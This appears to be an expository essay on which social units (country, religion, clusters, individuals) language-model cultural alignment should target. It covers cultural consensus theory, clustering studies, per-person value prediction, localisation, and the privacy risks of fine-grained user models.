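All this assumes that one set of answers applies to everybody. To check that, researchers put the correlations between all pairs of people in a table and calculate its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one underlying set of answers could account for. If the largest is much larger than the others, the data fit a single shared culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the usual rule that the largest should be more than three times the second largest.

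When every pair of people has the same correlation, the arithmetic is simple:

first eigenvalue = 1 + (number of people − 1) × correlation

every other eigenvalue = 1 − correlation

If four people's answers all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.4, and the other three are each 0.2. If the four people instead form two pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0 between pairs, each pair produces an eigenvalue of 1.8, so a single-culture model does not fit.

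| People | Eigenvalues | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, all correlating at 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 17 |
| Two pairs, 0.8 within and 0 across | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| Two pairs, 0.8 within and 0.5 across | 2.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Groups of 18 and 2, 0.8 within and 0 across | 14.6, 1.8, then 0.2 for the rest | 8.1 |

The last two rows show how easy the test is to pass. Two pairs with clearly different views count as one culture once the correlation between the pairs exceeds 0.45. A sample of twenty can also pass when two people's answers are entirely unrelated to the majority's. Worse, the model would estimate those two people's competence at about zero, so a researcher who trusted the estimate would conclude that they knew nothing, even if they were migrants with customs of their own.

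Language models pass this test easily. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* had small Qwen models play four personas for each of 20 countries and choose sides in 310 scenarios. All 20 country panels passed, with a median ratio above 22. Four personas played by the same model are likely to agree whatever the people of the country think, so a high ratio is informative only when the answers come from people.

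With real respondents, the test could replace the country label. A researcher could ask nurses in Singapore, Penang and Birmingham who fast during Ramadan about the meal before dawn. If one consensus fits them all, they share a culture on that subject. The researcher can then repeat the test for food, family or work without expecting the same groups each time. Romney and colleagues applied the theory to one coherent subject at a time, since someone who knows a lot about sailing may know nothing about tennis.

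### One consensus or several?

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture* (August 2026). They took World Values Survey answers on 12 subjects from ten countries, five with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with a lot (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They then asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, wording the request in six ways, which gave 60 sets of simulated answers per country.

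They estimated one consensus for the people of each country and another for the models, and compared the two. They also compared how much of the variation in answers each consensus accounted for, which measures how strongly the people or the models agreed among themselves.

| Subject | Countries | Questions with the same consensus answer | Variation accounted for, models minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
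| Corruption | Less diverse | 88% | +12.1 points |
| Corruption | More diverse | 80% | +22.8 points |
| Science and technology | Less diverse | 48% | +15.0 points |
| Science and technology | More diverse | 36% | +20.2 points |
| Happiness and well-being | Less diverse | 36% | −30.5 points |
| Happiness and well-being | More diverse | 44% | −3.1 points |

On corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the consensus among people but were too uniform. On science and technology, the models gave similar answers to one another, but these mostly differed from people's. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, there was a consensus among people but not among the models. A benchmark that compared only average answers would have missed the difference between the last two cases, since the models did badly in both.

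The models' agreement may be partly an artefact. Cultural consensus theory requires people to answer independently, and one model's answers to six wordings of the same question are hardly independent. Several of the ten models are also closely related.

The main limitation for this question is that Pothugunta and Lalor still fitted one consensus per country, even in the countries they chose for their diversity. If Malay and Chinese Malaysians had two different consensuses about religion, the analysis would have blended them. Their competence formula also doesn't distinguish answers that agree with the consensus from answers that oppose it, so a consistent dissenter can score as high as a conformist. And ethnic diversity is a doubtful guide to how many cultures a country contains, because ethnicity explains little of the disagreement about values.

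Other versions of the theory allow for several cultures. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, assume that each person follows one of several sets of answers, as supporters of opposing parties might on questions of policy. The correlation between two people is then a product of three correlations:

first person with own culture's answers × second person with own culture's answers × one culture's answers with the other's

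The third term is 1 if both people belong to the same culture and 0 if they belong to cultures with unrelated answers, which is why the two pairs in the example produce two equally large eigenvalues. The researcher sets the number of cultures, uses the model to sort people into them, and then checks whether data simulated from the fitted model have eigenvalues similar to those of the real data.

*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ordered answers, which most values surveys collect. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) describes software for such analyses, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a model with several consensuses to study what the public thinks about AI. With these tools, an obvious next step would be to pool the respondents from all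 ten countries and see whether the resulting groups follow borders.

The standard theory treats each question separately, so a group's view of one food can't be used to predict its view of another. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) link questions through embeddings, which lets them predict a group's answer to a question that nobody has asked. Their model also estimates the number of groups from the data. They tested it on judgements of risk, healthy food, leadership, faces and humour.

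The other obstacle is that all these models put each person in exactly one culture. The nurse may follow Malaysian habits when cooking and Singaporean ones at work. Separate analyses of food and work could capture that, but a single analysis of both would have to place the nurse in one culture.

### Groups that share a style

Researchers can also look for groups in how people write. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, David Bamman, Jacob Eisenstein and Tyler Schnoebelen grouped 14,464 American Twitter users by the words in their 9.2 million tweets from 2011. They counted how often each user wrote each of 10,000 common words and assigned each user at random to one of 20 clusters. A program then calculated each cluster's average word use, moved each user to the cluster whose average was closest to their own, and repeated the two steps.

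Although the program had no information about gender and the sample was balanced between men and women, 14 of the 17 reported clusters were at least 60% male or 60% female. Gender clearly affects how people write, but in several ways that an average conceals. For example, women overall used fewer dictionary words than men, 74.2 per hundred against 74.9. But in the most female cluster, where 90% of the users were women and the most typical word was "hubs" (for "husband"), the figure was 75.6, above the men's average.

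There were 1,242 men in mostly female clusters and 1,052 women in mostly male ones. A separate analysis suggests that people like these are not just random error. Among the women whose writing a program rated least typical of women, 40% of the people they regularly exchanged messages with were women, compared with 77% among the most typical.

The same procedure could test how well nationality predicts writing style. Researchers could cluster English-language posts from Singapore, Malaysia and Britain without using location, then count the posts from each country in each cluster. If most clusters came overwhelmingly from one country, nationality would be a useful guide to style. If night-shift workers or football fans from all three countries ended up together, it would be a poor one, though it might still predict other things about them, such as where they work.

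Clustering still depends on the researcher's judgement. Somebody chose to use 20 clusters, and the published list omits three that had fewer than 100 users. A small community could easily end up in one of the omitted clusters, or be spread across the large ones.

### Predicting one person at a time

Most disagreement about values is between people from the same country, so a developer might skip groups and start from what each person has said. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using World Values Survey answers from 93,279 people. They rewrote the answers as statements, such as "I feel very secure these days", in a coarse version with few options and a finer one with more. For 800 of these people, they gave GPT-4o and other models of the time either demographic details or up to 200 of the person's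 own statements, and had the models predict the person's answers to 39 other questions.

With the coarse answers, GPT-4o was right 60.3% of the time when given only demographic details, 60.6% when given 50 of the person's statements, and 63.5% when given 200.

| Method | Coarse answers | Finer answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details | 60.3% | 40.7% |
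| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The world's most common answer, for everybody | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The most common answer among people with similar views | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic details can't stand in for a person's values. GPT-4o's results only weakly support this, because the model did about as well with demographics as with 50 statements, and on the finer answers it did better with demographics than with 200. Simply giving everybody the world's most common answer worked better than either, so GPT-4o apparently made poor use of the information it was given.

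Training a model on each source is a fairer test of how much information the source contains. A small Llama model trained and tested with people's statements got 73.5% of the coarse answers right, while one trained and tested with demographics got 67.4%. Always choosing the most common answer would get 65.0%, so statements added 8.5 percentage points and demographics added 2.4.

For each person, the "similar views" method searches the rest of the survey for those who gave the most matching answers, wherever they live, and takes a majority vote among them. It uses no language model. In effect, it creates a new group around each person. It needs many people to search, though. When the number of candidates was cut from about 92,000 to 1,600, its score on the coarse answers fell from 73.7% to 70.4%.

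Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each continent's data. Most did well on their own continent, but the North American model did best for South Americans and the European model did best for Africans. A model trained on worldwide data matched or beat the continental models everywhere, which suggests that dividing the data by region gains little if the model can learn from individuals.

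Real services seldom have 200 survey answers per user, but they may have other data about them. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (October 2026), Lee, Perelli and colleagues tested whether such data can substitute. A model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read a person's film reviews, shopping history or answers to a survey and wrote a short profile, including guesses about traits such as age, income and party. To simulate a group, such as Democrats, they took 30 profiles that seemed to belong to it, had the model predict answers from each one, and averaged the predictions. They then compared the averages with the real answers in five American surveys.

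When a prompt stated only one attribute ("You are Male"), 15.1% of simulated people would have had to change their General Social Survey answers to match the real group. This error was 16.3% with profiles built from shopping histories and 16.9% with profiles built from film reviews, the same as with no information. Some of the error arose because profiles were placed in the wrong groups. When Lee and colleagues sorted profiles built from another survey by the respondents' real demographics, the error for those profiles fell from 18.4% to 15.9%. That was still no better than the one-attribute prompt, though the corrected profiles had a lower error than the prompt on some other surveys.

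Profiles worked best when they came from the survey that the model was predicting. When the model could learn from 80% of each person's answers and their real demographics, its errors in three runs were 11.1%, 13.9% and 15.3%, compared with 13.1%, 14.7% and 16.9% for the one-attribute prompt. The advantage was largest for small groups, which is encouraging for minorities, but researchers would have to interview them first. The study covers only Americans and groups defined by one attribute. It measures error for groups, so it doesn't show how well a profile predicts the person it describes.

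Both studies predict opinions, but many cultural questions are about something else. A model couldn't learn what people in Penang eat before dawn from a complete record of the nurse's values, because that is shared knowledge that has to be learned from a group. A chatbot also has no record of a new user who is asking a first question.

### Choosing the unit by task

Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest goal for much of the research on culture: localisation, the adaptation of a product to a particular audience. Companies were adapting software for other markets long before machine translation worked well, so localisation evidently doesn't require a full understanding of anyone's culture. Developers have to say what the product does, who will use it and how it should behave before they choose the groups.

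Nationality is relevant to questions about money and law, but dietary rules depend on religion. For a health chatbot, Zhou and colleagues suggest that medical literacy, or how well people understand health information, may matter more than nationality. A nurse and her patient may both be Malaysian but need very different answers about the same tablet. Developers can adapt a chatbot to users' medical literacy by explaining terms or leaving the explanations out.

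The right amount of adaptation also depends on the application. A recipe app can safely suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. A health chatbot that changes its advice because a user seems to belong to some culture might stereotype or stigmatise them. Zhou and colleagues think it might do better to make fewer assumptions and ask more questions.

Here is how the choice might go for the nurse:

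| Her question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| How do I renew my passport? | Malaysia, where she is a citizen |
| How much notice must I give if I resign? | Singapore's law and her contract |
| When do I have to stop eating? | Her religion and the city she is in |
| May I take this tablet while fasting? | Her religion, her health and what she already knows about the drug |
| How do I ask for a later meal break? | Her ward |

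Localisation has its own compromises. A website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets users choose between the Spanish of Mexico and that of Argentina. Zhou and colleagues regard this as both a practical and an ideological choice, because the company is deciding whose variety counts, and they would rather companies made such choices openly. A market is also often a country, so a company could adopt the vocabulary of localisation and still use nationality as its unit of culture.

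The proposal fits single-purpose products best. A general chatbot may get all five of the nurse's questions in one evening, and its developers can't know in advance who will use it. They would need a system that picks the relevant group for each question, which is harder than localising a recipe app.

### When a country is the right unit

The table suggests that a country is the right unit when the state or another national institution determines the answer and the developer knows which tie to the country matters. Questions about a passport depend on citizenship, while questions about a notice period depend on the place of work. With a single "country" field, the nurse would get a wrong answer to one of those questions, whichever of her two countries the field contained.

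Some laws also depend on more than a person's country. In Singapore, a separate court handles divorces between Muslims, so a chatbot given only a user's country of residence could direct her to the wrong court.

Countries are also the natural unit for comparing a model with a whole national population. Country predicts some answers, so it can serve as an easy first guess about a new user, provided that the system replaces it as soon as better information is available.

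AlKhamissi and colleagues propose treating the nation as one layer of culture among several, alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. They also suggest comparing how people use an idea such as freedom, kinship or authority in law, religion, activism and everyday talk, and asking communities which categories matter to them. A benchmark built this way might show that "family" means much the same in Malaysian and Singaporean courts but something different in conversation at home.

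In a dataset, layers could be separate columns for citizenship, residence, languages, religion and occupation, any of which a participant could leave blank. Researchers could later regroup the participants without recruiting new ones. Using the layers is harder than storing them, because current models given several attributes tend to rely on just one.

### What finer units cost

Smaller groups leave less data for each, as happened with the regional benchmarks. Dividing a random sample of 1,000 people into 20 equal groups raises the margin of error for an evenly split question from about 3 percentage points to about 14 within each group.

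Cultural consensus theory suggests that fine units don't always need large samples. Romney and colleagues expected six to ten people to be enough to establish the answers on subjects where members of a culture agree strongly. Ten nurses could probably explain how their ward arranges meals during Ramadan, but they couldn't show how opinion on the ward divides over a pay offer. With so few people, it would also be hard to distinguish a second consensus from a couple of unusual individual views. Developers could therefore use fine units for customs that most members share, but would need large samples, and hence coarser units, for matters on which members disagree.

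Groups found in data may also mean nothing to the people in them. People know what "Malaysian" means, so someone given that label can say that it is wrong or irrelevant. If a program puts her in cluster 14, she can't tell whether it is right, and no community can check what the program has inferred about the cluster. Researchers also can't recruit more members by advertising for them.

A cluster without a demographic label can still overlap with a familiar demographic group. One of the mostly male Twitter clusters was marked by features of African American English. A company that gave users in that cluster worse service would be treating many Black users worse, even though its data did not include race. To detect this, auditors would have to compare the clusters with the broad categories they were meant to replace.

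Individual models pose the greatest privacy risk. Jiang and colleagues point out that these models need deeply private information, and that people who come to see a chatbot as a sympathetic person may reveal still more. Someone who knows a user's values in detail is also well placed to manipulate that user's politics. Lee and colleagues also warn of political microtargeting. They published their code but withheld the profiles, because a profile drawn from one person's records could help identify that person.

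A country label reveals little about a person, because millions of people share it. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers could in principle single out one person on Earth, since they allow 8.6 billion combinations. Real answers identify people less efficiently because they are correlated and unevenly split, but the people in Jiang and colleagues' data gave 242 answers each on average. Some of those concern belief in God, trust in the government or attitudes to homosexuality, and in some countries a user could be fired or arrested if a record of these answers leaked.
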